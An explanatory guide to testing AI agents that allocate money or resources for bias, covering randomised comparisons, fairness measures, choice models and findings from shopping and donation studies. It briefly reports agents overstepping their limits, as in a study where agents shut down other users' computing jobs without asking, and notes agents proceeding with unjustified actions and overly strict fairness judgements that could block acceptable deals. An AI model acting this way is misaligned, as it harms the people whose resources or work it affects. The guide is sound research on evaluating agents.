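# How to test AI agents for bias when they allocate money and other resources for people

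## AI agents that allocate for other people

An allocation agent is an AI system that divides or spends a limited resource for someone else. The resource is usually money, but it can also be staff time or computing capacity. A household can have an agent buy its groceries, a foundation can have one sort grant proposals, and a donor can have one choose between charities. The agent should serve the aims of the resource's owner, but the owner doesn't see most of its work. The agent can therefore repeatedly favour certain options for reasons the owner would reject, and the owner may never notice.

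Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Chatbots run on the same models. As Genasci Smith, Wu and King explain in *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, whereas an agent uses outside tools to work through the many steps of a task, such as searching databases, comparing prices and paying with stored payment details. Agents range from those that pause for approval before each action to those that run a whole workflow unsupervised.

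For questions of bias, it matters most who does the selecting. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) call it assistance when the AI draws up a shortlist and the person chooses from it, and delegation when the AI selects a product and the person only approves the purchase. The approval step does not turn delegation into assistance. A donor who approves a finished list of payments has seen the list but knows nothing about the appeals left out of it.

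### Agents that already donate and buy

In September 2026 Trussell, a British anti-poverty charity, received what it describes as the UK's first donation made entirely through an AI agent (Lake, *First AI agent donation made to a UK charity*, UK Fundraising, 1 December 2026). The donor talked with an agent on the website of GoCardless, a bank payments company, as part of a testing programme run by the UK's financial regulator. The agent explained Trussell's work, offered monthly gifts of 5, 10 or 15 pounds and set up a Direct Debit, a standing permission to collect money from a bank account. But the donor chose the amount, entered the bank details and authorised the payments, and the conversation concerned only one charity, so the agent allocated nothing and no bias between charities could arise.

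TrueLayer, another payments company, announced on 27 November that a Papa Johns agent had helped a customer order pizza and then paid straight from the customer's bank account. The Slovenian magazine Monitor reports, in *Umetna inteligenca je prvič sama naročila in plačala pico brez bančne kartice*, that the agent proposed nine small pizzas based on a description of the occasion and the guests' dietary needs, and paid once the customers had confirmed. The customer sets a spending limit in advance, and the bank declines any payment above it. This limits how much money a customer can lose through a bad choice, but it does not affect which pizzas the agent proposes. Neely (2026), in *The first agent payment was a pizza*, points out that the agent belonged to the seller, which makes it a sales channel.

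Other agents work for the buyer. Guo and colleagues list Meta's Muse, which researches products and buys them with the consumer's approval, and Amazon's Buy for Me, which completes purchases from outside merchants. The platform zooidfund lets donors' own agents assess funding requests and pay out donations. Use is still very low on some platforms. Neely relays figures Uber gave its investors showing that outside AI agents placed four ride bookings and about 500 food orders in Halloween week, out of roughly 320 million in total.

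### One thousand dollars and ten appeals

A donor might give an agent 1,000 dollars and ask it to divide the money among ten fundraising appeals to help people in need as much as possible. Each appeal has a title, a summary and a page of text. Some also have audited accounts, a running count of earlier donors or a closing date. The donor is the principal, the person or organisation whose resources the agent allocates and whose aims it should serve. Each appeal is an option, something the agent could fund or choose.

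"Principal" is a term from the law of agency, under which a human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. Software cannot owe this duty because it has no legal personhood. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to place the duty on the companies that build and deploy agents. They also doubt that private lawsuits would enforce it well, because users cannot see a breach and each breach does them little harm. A test across many decisions can reveal breaches that a single user could not detect.

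At least six decisions lie between the donor's instruction and the payments, and a bias can enter at any of them.

If an agent finds the ten appeals by searching a giving site, the site's ranking shapes which ones it sees. The best evidence on how agents search comes from shopping. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated online marketplaces where every request has exactly one best product. They ran each task in a neutral version of the shop and in a version that steers customers with sponsored slots, skewed rankings, costs revealed late and similar devices. Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral shops and 17.3% in the steering ones. The hardest tasks had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. On these, GPT-5.6-Sol, set to reason at length, bought the best product in 90% of neutral runs. In the steering shop it failed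 in all 50 runs, stopping on page 1 each time. On a giving site that lists promoted appeals first, an agent that stops this early would miss the appeals on later pages.

An agent given ten appeals will often cut them to a shortlist based on titles and summaries, where wording matters a lot. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), a second AI rewrote product descriptions to attract AI buyers. Products with rewritten descriptions gained 2.5 to 6 percentage points of market share on average, although the products themselves had not changed. A shortlist can also mislead a person who makes the final choice from it. In the theoretical model of Guo and colleagues, an assistant ranks products correctly and shows each shopper the best two. Some shoppers still end up worse off than without AI, because the best product's price stands out next to that particular runner-up.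 They switch to the runner-up, but the money they save is worth less to them than the quality they lose.

Next the agent chooses which appeals to open and read in full. Models differ in how many options they open before choosing. In an example from *MemoryArena* (2026), GPT-5-mini bought the first moisturiser it opened, for $19.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash went on to a fifth product, which met the request and cost $13.45. An agent that chose appeals the way GPT-5-mini chose a moisturiser would fund the first acceptable one on the donor's list.

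Prominence also affects the next step, when the agent judges the evidence. Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Visits to the product rose from 45 to 60 out of 60 runs, but purchases rose from 0 to 48. The agents had already been looking at the product in most runs, but they judged it differently in its new place. Word order had a similar effect. When a request named two preferences without ranking them, such as low weight and long battery life, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the product that was best on the first-named preference, among those it had inspected, in 86 of 100 runs. A donor who writes "help the poorest, and help many" might get a different allocation from one who writes "help many, and help the poorest". Agents also treated missing facts as settled. When the full price appeared only on the product page, GPT-5.6-Terra bought the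 deceptively cheap product in 35 of 60 runs. The error rates do not carry over to donations, because these shopping tasks were designed to have one right answer and a choice among ten appeals does not have one, but the habits behind the errors may well carry over.

Shopping studies mostly end with the choice of a product, but a donor's agent also has to decide how much to give each recipient. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) examines this step with synthetic fundraising appeals. The amounts can be biased even when the choice of recipients looks reasonable. An agent could split 1,000 dollars among the same three appeals as 334, 333 and 333, or as 700, 200 and 100. Giving 100 dollars to each of ten appeals also implies a judgement that no difference between them is worth acting on.

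Finally, the agent can hold money back, because the evidence is thin or because a better use may turn up. Current methods of building and testing agents discourage this. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) uses the term "compliance bias" for the incentive to proceed when proceeding is not justified. An agent that guesses a missing detail and happens to finish the task scores well, while one that stops to ask may score poorly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) counts an agent as declining to act only if it raises the problem before doing anything consequential, so a warning after the payment does not count. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) studied how coding agents respond to reports of bugs that do not exist, and concluded that agents need to be told that doing nothing is a valid outcome. This also applies to a donor's instruction. "Divide 1,000 dollars among these ten" can easily mean that the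 agent must give away all the money, so an agent that does may simply be obeying. To test whether an agent is too eager to give, a tester has to tell it that it may hold money back.

The donor can't tell from the statement why an appeal received nothing. The agent may never have found it, may have dropped it because of a dull title, or may have read it closely and turned it down. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out more generally that users may not see the options an agent passed over or how it reasoned.

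Small biases at early steps also multiply. Suppose two appeals would do equal good, but only one has published accounts. The agent shortlists the documented appeal 90% of the time and the other 60% of the time. If shortlisted, the documented appeal is opened 90% of the time and the other 70% of the time. After reading either appeal in full, the agent funds it half the time. The documented appeal then gets money in about 40% of runs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5) and the other in 21% (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5). Someone who tested only the final funding decision would find no bias.

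### Bias, noise and the randomised comparison

If the donor gives the same instruction twice, the payments will probably differ. Part of that difference is noise, which is variation between runs of the same decision that has no consistent direction. Some noise remains even when a tester sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. *Iterating Toward Better Search* (2026), a study of AI shopping assistants, explains that the order in which graphics chips add numbers can change the rounding, and therefore the result.

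An agent is biased, not just noisy, when a feature consistently affects its allocations more than the chosen standard says it should. Which standard to choose is itself disputed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a model's apparent preferences from the imprecision of its choices, and includes a term for the tendency to repeat the previous action. This tendency consistently favors earlier choices, so an agent that funds the same appeals as last month merely because it funded them then is biased, even if the repetition looks like a lapse.

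A randomised comparison is the simplest way to tell bias from noise. The tester changes one feature of one option, randomly chooses which runs include the change, and compares the averages. Say the agent divides the 1,000 dollars 200 times, and in 100 of those runs, chosen at random, appeal seven includes the extra sentence "We must raise the rest by Friday". The appeal receives an average of 130 dollars with the sentence and 100 dollars without it. Because the runs were assigned at random, only the sentence and noise can explain the difference. That difference of 30 dollars, or three percentage points of the budget, is the estimated attribute effect, which is the change in an option's share when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed.

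A confidence interval gives a range that shows how much of the 30 dollars might be luck. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times and worked out a 95% interval each time, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. Suppose payments to appeal seven typically differ from their average by about 60 dollars (a standard deviation of 60). With 100 runs in each group, the interval goes from about 13 to 47 dollars, so an effect of zero is hard to believe. With only ten runs in each group, the same 30-dollar gap has an interval from about −26 to 86 dollars. That result is compatible with a large bias and with none at all, so it would be a mistake to report it as evidence of no bias. In the coding study, for example, agents correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning effort and in 65.8% at the highest, but each figure had an interval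 of about seven points either way, and the study found no significant effect.

Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight products in a grid, 500 times for each type of product. Each time, they shuffled the positions, assigned labels such as "Sponsored" at random and made small changes to prices and ratings. All three models they tested, which date from 2025, favoured the top row, and GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured the first column. Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference. An update to one model changed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so results like these may not hold for a model's next version.

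The agents that Allouah and colleagues tested also avoided products with a "Sponsored" label. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that purchases in the sponsored slot jumped from 0 to 48. But the two studies used different models and tested different features. Allouah and colleagues varied the label independently of the position, whereas Li and colleagues' sponsored slot combined a label with a place near the top. An agent that avoids the label can still favor products near the top.

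### Three suspected biases

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that agents trained to mimic human decisions may take on human-like biases and blind spots. Three suspected biases stand out for agents that give away money, and each involves a feature that a careful human donor would also consider.

Legibility is how easily an agent can read, verify and compare options using the available documents and data. An agent may favour an appeal with audited accounts and a tidy budget over one from a village group that does better work but has nobody to write reports. However, documents also protect against fraud, and an agent that cannot visit the village has little other evidence.

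Herding means following other people's choices more than is justified by what those choices reveal about the options. If appeal four already has 900 donors, some may know the organisation first-hand, and their gifts are real evidence about it. The total is much weaker evidence if most of the 900 gave because several hundred others had.

Overvaluing urgency means giving a deadline or urgent wording more weight than the loss from waiting justifies. Sometimes that loss is real, as when a family needs a tent far more on the night after a flood than a month later. But a fundraiser can easily add "by Friday" to any appeal, so the agent has to work out what would be lost if the money arrived after Friday.

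## What an allocation is compared with when it is called biased

To judge whether an allocation is biased, a tester has to choose what to compare it with: the principal's own aims, a fixed measure of welfare or fairness, human judgement on the same cases, or the agent's own behaviour when only an irrelevant feature changes. The agent gave appeal seven an extra 30 dollars because it included the sentence "We must raise the rest by Friday". The donor may have wanted that if the deadline is real, and a panel of people reading the same appeals might have added 30 dollars too. But if the tester holds that wording alone should never affect the amount, the agent is biased whatever the donor or the panel thinks.

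An invented example shows how these standards differ. Suppose all ten appeals buy food parcels that each feed one person for a month. Appeal one supplies a parcel for 10 dollars, appeal two for 12.50 dollars and the other eight for 20 dollars. No appeal can use more than 500 dollars.

### The principal's own aims

It is the donor's money, so the natural question is whether the agent did what the donor wanted. Let U(a) be the value of allocation a to the principal. The agent's loss is then

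loss = U(best allocation) − U(actual allocation)

where the best allocation is the most valuable one the budget permits. If the donor wants to feed as many people as possible, U is the number of parcels. Giving 500 dollars each to appeals one and two buys 90 parcels, which is the most that 1,000 dollars can buy. Giving 100 dollars to every appeal buys 58, a loss of 32.

*The Confidence Game* (2026), a study of AI agents that misstate their confidence to the people who delegate to them, expresses such a loss as a percentage of what the user stood to gain from an honest agent. The same can be done here, with the best allocation in place of the honest agent:

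loss in percent = 100 × (U(best) − U(actual)) / (U(best) − U(without the agent))

If the donor would have split the money evenly without help, the agent could have added 32 parcels, raising the total from 58 to 90. An agent that buys 79 parcels has lost 11 of those 32, or 34%. A loss above 100% means the donor would have done better alone.

Carelessness can also lose parcels, so a loss alone doesn't show bias. To find a bias, the tester compares the average loss in runs with and without the feature under study. The difference also shows how much the bias matters to the donor. For example, if urgent wording moves 30 dollars from appeal eight to appeal seven, the loss doesn't change, because both sell parcels at the same price.

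But testers rarely know U. The instruction "Help people in need as much as possible" doesn't settle whether a month of food for one person is worth more than a week of food for four. The same behaviour can also be good or bad service depending on what the principal asked for. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) found that many agents recommend more expensive options to richer users. It is unclear what this gap means for users' welfare unless they ask for the cheapest option.

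This standard also considers only the principal's interests. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which two agents buy for two desks of one department, and one agent holds the whole budget. That agent can fill the other desk's list only by giving up at least one item on its own desk's list. Doing so hurts its own desk but may benefit the department.

### A fixed measure of welfare or fairness

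A tester can instead use the same measure of how good an allocation is, W, for every agent, whatever its principal asked for. The shortfall is W(best allocation) − W(actual allocation). This lets an auditor compare agents that work for different people, and it can also protect recipients, who have no say in the donor's aims.

Many such measures include the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and approaches 1 when one recipient gets everything. For n recipients who receive amounts x₁ to xₙ, it is

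Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2 × n² × the average amount)

where the sum counts each pair in both orders. In the example, the even split has a Gini of 0 and the allocation that buys the most parcels has a Gini of 0.8.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, ranked 20 language models by a measure of this kind. Each model played the mayor of a small town and handed out tasks, one at a time, to 12 members, which were smaller language models of unequal ability. A member earned a commission for every task it received, even if it failed, so the tasks were the resource being allocated. Each of the 63 cases had 50 tasks, made up of factual questions and mathematics problems. Shi and colleagues grouped the tasks so that the same members tended to do well throughout a case. The mayor could then get more done by relying on the ablest members, but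 this left the others with little income.

They measured return as correct answers divided by computing cost, and multiplied it by evenness:

score = (1 − Gini) × return

They also scored some simple rules that need no language model.

| Allocator | Evenness (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the top model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High, the bottom model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
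| Random choice of member | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Member with the fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| One of the members with the best return so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

(The scores differ slightly from the product of the two columns, probably because they are averages over the cases.)

Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models, and the last two rules in the table beat all of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean utilitarian, putting total output ahead of equality. The simple rules cast doubt on this, since a rule that allocates only by return reached 122 and no model got above 70. GPT-5-High shared out the work much less evenly than the fewest-tasks rule, yet its return was only about five points higher, which looks more like poor allocation than a preference for output.

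The result for random choice also shows how much the ranking depends on W. Random choice ranks below all 20 models on return alone and above all 20 on evenness alone. The mayor's instructions were to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", but they didn't specify how much return to give up for a more even distribution, so a model could follow a sensible reading of them and still score badly.

Shi and colleagues then had nine models reason more briefly, in a single sentence in the strictest condition. Inequality rose in nearly all of them. DeepSeek-V3's Gini coefficient, for example, rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Return rose in five models and fell in four, so the detailed results don't support the paper's description of this change as a shift towards efficiency. Hunyuan-TurboS's Gini rose from 0.55 to 0.74 while its return fell from 69 to 47. Someone testing a donation agent should at least let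 it reason for as long as it will be able to in use.

Their finding about initial labels is more relevant to the worries about charity. The mayor saw a profile of each member's scores on standard tests and a running record of its actual results. Grok 4's allocation of tasks followed the profiles closely (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match) and the actual results only weakly (0.26). For DeepSeek-V3 the figures were 0.56 and 0.76. Shi and colleagues infer that models which rank high as chatbots give more weight to a member's profile than to its results. A donor's agent that did the same would keep funding a famous charity after its results turned out to be mediocre.

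The evidence for this is only correlational, though. The profiles partly reflect real ability, and last-placed GPT-5-High followed actual returns almost as closely as DeepSeek-V3 did (0.74). To show that members get tasks because of the label itself, a tester would have to swap profiles between members and see whether the tasks move with the profiles.

A good total can also hide harm to individuals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) had researchers' agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs, and scored each group by the value of the work it finished. Some agents shut down other people's jobs without asking. Groups in which this happened usually scored higher, despite the harm to the owners of those jobs. The paper therefore also reported how evenly the results were spread across users.

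Evenness also needs care as a standard of comparison. Giving ten appeals equal sums does not treat people equally if one appeal serves 1,000 families and another serves ten. A low score for evenness may reflect a model's ability to construct an allocation more than its preferences. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) reports that some models behave very differently when they choose an allocation from a menu than when they must produce one themselves.

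### Human judgement on the same cases

People can often say whether a division is acceptable without being able to write down U or W. A tester can put the same cases to people and to the agent and compute

agreement = number of matching answers / number of cases

One way to compare two allocations of money is to take the smaller of the two shares for each appeal and add these up to get the overlap. Suppose a panel of people would on average give 20% to each of appeals one and two and 7.5% to each of the other eight. The even split then overlaps with the panel's average allocation by 80%, and the allocation that buys the most parcels overlaps with it by 40%.

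*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison using answers from 150 people. Each person answered ten questions about dividing ten items among four pirates, with a stated value for every item. Some were asked whether their own share was acceptable, and others whether they would swap it for another pirate's. Each model then answered the same questions in the same order, giving about 1,500 matched answers per model. The seven models in the main comparison agreed with the matching person 55 to 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random answers to yes-or-no questions.

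That range somewhat understates how closely the models match people, because people disagree with each other and no single answer can match them all. When Han and colleagues compared each model's most common answer with the most common human answer, agreement rose to between 60 and 82%. It was highest for very small and very large shares, where people mostly agreed with each other. More advanced models did no better. Phi-4, a small model, agreed most with people on both measures, ahead of GPT-5.6-Terra.

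Most of the models were also stricter than people. The table shows how often each accepted an allocation, by the fairness guarantee it met.

| Guarantee | People | Phi-4 | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody prefers another's share (envy-free) | 81% | 97% | 100% |
| Everyone gets at least a quarter of the total, by their own valuation | 66% | 64% | 47% |
| Everyone gets at least what they could secure by making four piles and taking the worst | 46% | 19% | 0.7% |
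| Any envy disappears once one item is removed from the envied share | 39% | 22% | 4% |

One model, DeepSeek-70B, accepted the weaker guarantees about as often as people did. Han and colleagues warn against treating strictness as caution. When items can't be split, there is often no perfectly fair division, and an agent that insists on one may block a deal that everyone involved would have accepted.

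These questions differ from a donor's because each model judged its own share, whereas a donation agent divides money among others. The scenarios also left out need and merit, and the participants came mainly from the United States and Canada.

The best argument for having an agent match human judgement is practical. People's answers reflect knowledge about fairness that no formula has captured, and recipients may not accept decisions that most people find wrong. But human answers depend on which question is asked. People found their share acceptable 73% of the time, but kept it only 31% of the time when offered a swap. Training on human answers can also raise agreement without improving judgement. When Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 on them, its agreement rose on some of the questions about acceptable shares because it had started answering yes every time.

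People may also share the biases a tester is looking for. If donors herd, an agent that herds will match them well. *FairFund-Bench* scores how closely models follow human ideas of who deserves help, but it treats these ideas as a human heuristic because they include giving less to people whose own mistakes caused their need. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and are negotiated by the people affected, rather than the preferences of a user or of humanity as a whole.

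Human judgement therefore works better as a reference point than as a goal. Testers can use large gaps between the agent and the panel to find cases to examine, but someone then has to work out whether the agent or the panel is wrong. Han and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for cases where people agree with each other and cases where they don't. Matching human judgement becomes a goal only if the donor asks the agent to choose as the donor would, and then the agent should match the donor's judgement.

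### Equal treatment when only an irrelevant feature differs

The last standard requires no view about the best allocation. The tester changes a feature that should not matter and measures the attribute effect:

attribute effect = average share with the feature − average share without it

An unbiased agent has an effect of zero, give or take noise. For agents that pick one option instead of dividing a sum, Allouah and colleagues used a conditional logit model. It gives each product a score V, which adds up the weights of its features, and sets

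chance of choosing product j = exp(Vⱼ) / (sum of exp(Vₖ) over all products k)

Measuring how a product's position on the page affects an agent's choice doesn't require deciding which product is best. Claude Sonnet 4's weight for the top row was 1.224, so its odds of choosing a product there were about 3.4 times its odds of choosing an identical product directly below (exp(1.224) ≈ 3.4). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure was 1.4.

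This matters most where people disagree about the right answer. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) used 218 moral dilemmas to study omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. In one dilemma, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the model is asked whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to act, and the model is asked whether to stop them. A model that favours killing the deer should answer yes and then no, and a model that opposes it should answer no and then yes. Lee and colleagues accept both patterns. But a model that answers no both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so it must be responding to something besides the deer's fate.

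Gemma-3-12B answered no twice in 55% of the dilemmas, and Gemini-2.0-Flash did so in 6%. Gemini-2.0-Flash also answered yes twice in 23%, which is the opposite bias. A tester could adapt the method by asking an agent in some runs whether to send $100 to appeal four, and in other runs whether to stop a $100 payment that is about to go out.

A test of equal treatment still requires somebody to decide that the difference between the cases is irrelevant. If a knowledgeable colleague scheduled the payment, the schedule is evidence for making it. The "by Friday" sentence raises the same difficulty. The test also doesn't measure the quality of the allocation. An agent that always funds the worst appeals, however the tester words or orders them, would pass.

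### One budget, four verdicts

Suppose three agents divide the donor's 1,000 dollars, and the tester also runs each agent many times with appeal nine moved to the top of the list. The first agent in the table then shifts an average of 150 dollars from appeal two to appeal nine. The other two agents' allocations don't change.

| Usual allocation | Loss in parcels | Gini | Overlap with panel | Effect of listing appeal nine first |
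|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 dollars each to appeals one and two | 0 | 0.8 | 40% | 15 points |
| 100 dollars to every appeal | 32 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| 500 dollars each to appeals nine and ten | 40 | 0.8 | 15% | 0 |

The agent that buys the most food on the usual list is the only one that fails equal treatment. The even split does best on fairness and on agreement with people, but it buys a month's food for 32 fewer people. Giving the money to appeals nine and ten fails on everything except equal treatment. A tester can work out the loss, the Gini and the overlap from one list of payments, but needs repeated runs to find an attribute effect, which is what the last column shows.

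### When the principal's aims are vague

Most donors will not supply a formula, but the tester can ask them to choose between concrete options, such as buying 90 parcels through two charities or 58 through ten. The tester should write down the answers before running the agent, so that the results can't influence the record of what the donor wanted.

If the tester can't ask the donor what they want, they can use a test that works for almost any aim. Allouah and colleagues told their agents that the shopper had no particular requirements, then offered products that were identical except that one was cheaper or better rated, which any ordinary shopper would prefer. When its rating was only 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of runs. For a donation agent, the tester could offer two appeals that are identical except that one platform keeps 3% of each gift and the other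 keeps 5%.

For everything else, the tester can score the allocation under several plausible readings of the instruction. Funding appeals nine and ten is never better than funding appeals one and two, whether the donor cares about parcels, evenness or a mixture of the two, because it is just as uneven and buys 40 fewer parcels. But a donor who cares enough about spreading the money may prefer the even split, so the tester should report its loss under each reading and let the donor choose between the readings.

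## The case for controlled experiments

Suppose a donor reviews a year of an agent's payments and finds that appeals with audited accounts received twice as much as appeals without them. The agent may be biased towards paperwork. But organisations that can afford an audit may also run better programmes, and the agent may be responding to that difference. The records fit both explanations, and a second year of records would too, because audited accounts and good programmes would still tend to occur together.

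Advocates of controlled experiments argue that a tester can separate the effect of the accounts from the effect of the quality of the work only by changing the accounts and nothing else. If the same appeal gets more money with the accounts attached, the quality of its work can't be the reason, because the work is the same in both versions. Allouah and colleagues relied on this argument when they gave products an "Overall Pick" label at random. Good products were no more likely to get the label than bad ones, so hidden quality could not explain the label's effect.

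An experiment can also present cases that the donor's records lack. If the agent's list never included a village group without accounts, past payments can't show how the agent would treat one.

### Building the test

The tester starts by writing down the standard, because it determines what to change. If the standard is equal treatment, the tester has to change something that should not affect the allocation. Audited accounts often should affect it, so the tester can write two appeals that both say the same outside auditor confirmed the same cost per food parcel, then attach to one of them a twelve-page report that repeats the finding. The extra pages add no information about results, so any effect they have counts as a bias.

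The options should otherwise be as similar as possible. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) took 50 pairs of products from an online test store. The products in each pair were from the same category, and their ratings differed by at most 10 percentage points and their prices by at most 50%. The researchers dropped products whose titles already contained sales talk such as "top-rated". In a stricter version they used only pairs with equal ratings, and in the strictest they also edited the pages to make the prices equal.

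A tester can compare two appeals that aren't identical by swapping the feature being tested between them. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) did this in a simulated grocery shop for *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They promoted one product of each pair to half of the agents and the other product to the other half. Any advantage one product has apart from the promotion then cancels out, so if promotion has no effect, agents choose the promoted product half the time.

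A tester interested in documents, donor counts and deadlines could run three separate experiments, but a factorial design covers all three at once. It uses every combination of the features, which makes eight versions of appeal seven. With 25 runs of each version, every feature is present in 100 runs and absent in 100, so 200 runs do the work of three experiments with 200 runs each. The design also shows whether one feature changes the effect of another. These invented figures give the average payment to appeal seven in dollars:

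| | No deadline | "By Friday" |
|---|---|---|
| No accounts | 85 | 130 |
| Accounts | 115 | 130 |

The deadline adds 30 dollars on average, as in the earlier example, but it adds 45 dollars when the appeal has no accounts and 15 when it has them. A tester who used only appeals with accounts would have found half the average effect.

Each new feature doubles the number of combinations, so testing every combination of ten features would take 1,024 versions. Allouah and colleagues instead drew the features at random for every run.

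The tester should also shuffle the order of the appeals in every run, along with any labels such as "Appeal A", since an agent may favor a certain position or letter. Every run should start in a fresh session so that the agent can't see and repeat its earlier choices. The tester also needs to repeat each test, because an agent's choices can vary even when nothing has changed. Halimeh and colleagues ran 100 agents for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of promotion.

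Most shopping experiments require the agent to buy something. This can exaggerate a bias, because an agent that finds both options poor still has to pick one and may choose based on a trivial feature. A donation test should therefore let the agent give nothing, and its wording should not discourage that choice. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) let a shopping agent stop or ask for clarification, but also told it in the main prompt that the user wanted a completed purchase and that it should stop only if the product was unsuitable.

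Before the first run, the tester writes down which effects to estimate, how to calculate them, which runs to discard and how large an effect would matter to the donor. Otherwise, a tester who makes many comparisons can easily mistake chance for bias. If an agent has no biases and a tester makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

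### A model of the agent's choices

Once several features vary at the same time, the tester needs a model to separate their effects. The conditional logit model introduced earlier gives each option a score V. For an agent that picks one appeal, the score could be

V = θ + β₁ × documents + β₂ × ln(donors) + β₃ × deadline + β₄ × first

θ is a constant for each appeal that covers everything the tester never changes, such as its cause, its country and its cost per parcel. "Documents" is 1 if the appeal has the extra report and 0 if it doesn't, and "deadline" and "first" work the same way for the urgent sentence and the top place in the list. The logarithm of the number of donors makes each doubling count equally, so going from 10 donors to 20 adds as much as going from 500 to 1,000. The four β weights measure how strongly the agent responds to each feature. Because the same appeal appears both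 with and without each feature, the tester can estimate the weights separately from θ. Giving nothing is one more option, with a constant as its score.

The model also adds a random term to every score to represent noise. The usual assumption about how this term varies gives the earlier formula for an option's chance of being chosen. The formula implies that a new charity appeal takes support from all the others in proportion to their current chances, which is doubtful if, for example, the new appeal serves the same village as one of them.

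In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, an "Overall Pick" label nearly tripled the odds that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product, where the odds are the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it. The label had a weight of 1.060, and a weight of β multiplies the odds by exp(β). If the model would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, the label raises that to 24.3%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raises the same 10% to 42.6%. A label warning that only a few items remained, the nearest thing in the experiment to an urgent appeal, had no clear effect on two models and slightly lowered the odds for the third.

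Comparing the weights of two features shows how much of a change in one makes up for a change in the other. A move from the bottom row to the top row made up for roughly a doubling of the price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but for an increase of only 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the same way, a tester could work out how much more a parcel from a documented appeal can cost before the agent prefers one from an undocumented appeal.

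Cherep and colleagues used a simpler model for their product pairs, in which the weights add directly to the probability of a choice. A weight of 0.2 then means 20 percentage points. The same approach suits an agent that divides a budget, with each appeal's share of the budget in place of the probability. Each weight then measures how much an attribute changes an appeal's share, in percentage points of the budget.

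### Two hundred paired choices

Suppose an agent chooses 200 times between two appeals that are identical except that one includes an extra report. The tester puts the appeal with the report first in 100 runs and second in the other 100.

| Order | Documented appeal wins | Other appeal wins |
|---|---|---|
| Documented appeal first | 80 | 20 |
| Documented appeal second | 40 | 60 |

The documented appeal wins 120 of 200 choices, or 60%. The appeal listed first wins 140 (80 + 60), or 70%. The agent therefore favors documented appeals, but it favors the first appeal listed more strongly. A tester who always listed the documented appeal first would have reported that it wins 80% of the time, while one who always listed it second would have reported 40% and concluded that the agent is biased against documented appeals.

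In the simpler model, having documents raises an appeal's chance of winning by 20 percentage points (from 40% to 60%), and appearing first raises it by 40 points (from 30% to 70%). In the logit model, the weights are about 0.49 and 0.90, so documents multiply the odds of winning by 1.63 and appearing first multiplies them by 2.45. When the documented appeal appears first, its odds are therefore 4 to 1, which matches its 80 wins and 20 losses. The 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure is about 54% to 66%, if the 200 runs are independent decisions.

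The experiment doesn't show whether first place helps documented appeals more than undocumented ones. It might, perhaps because the agent reads a long report only if it comes at the start. To find out, the tester would add pairs in which both appeals have the report and pairs in which neither does, and compare how often the first appeal wins in each group.

The 80% figure still has some use for the donor, because it describes how the agent will behave on a giving site that always lists documented charities first. But a donor who wants to change that behavior needs to know that shuffling the list would do more than telling the agent to ignore reports.

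### Nudges in a game with hidden prizes

A nudge steers people's choices by changing how options appear, without taking any option away. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, tested eight language models with a game that Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths had designed for people. The published version, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), covers 14 models.

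The player sees a table whose columns are baskets and whose rows are kinds of prize, each worth a stated number of points. Each cell shows how many prizes of that kind the basket holds, but all the cells start out hidden. The player can reveal cells one at a time, usually for 2 points each, and then picks a basket. The score is the basket's value minus the points spent on reveals. On average, picking at random earns 150 points and the best strategy earns about 184. The human baseline came from the original experiment, and the models played matching rounds.

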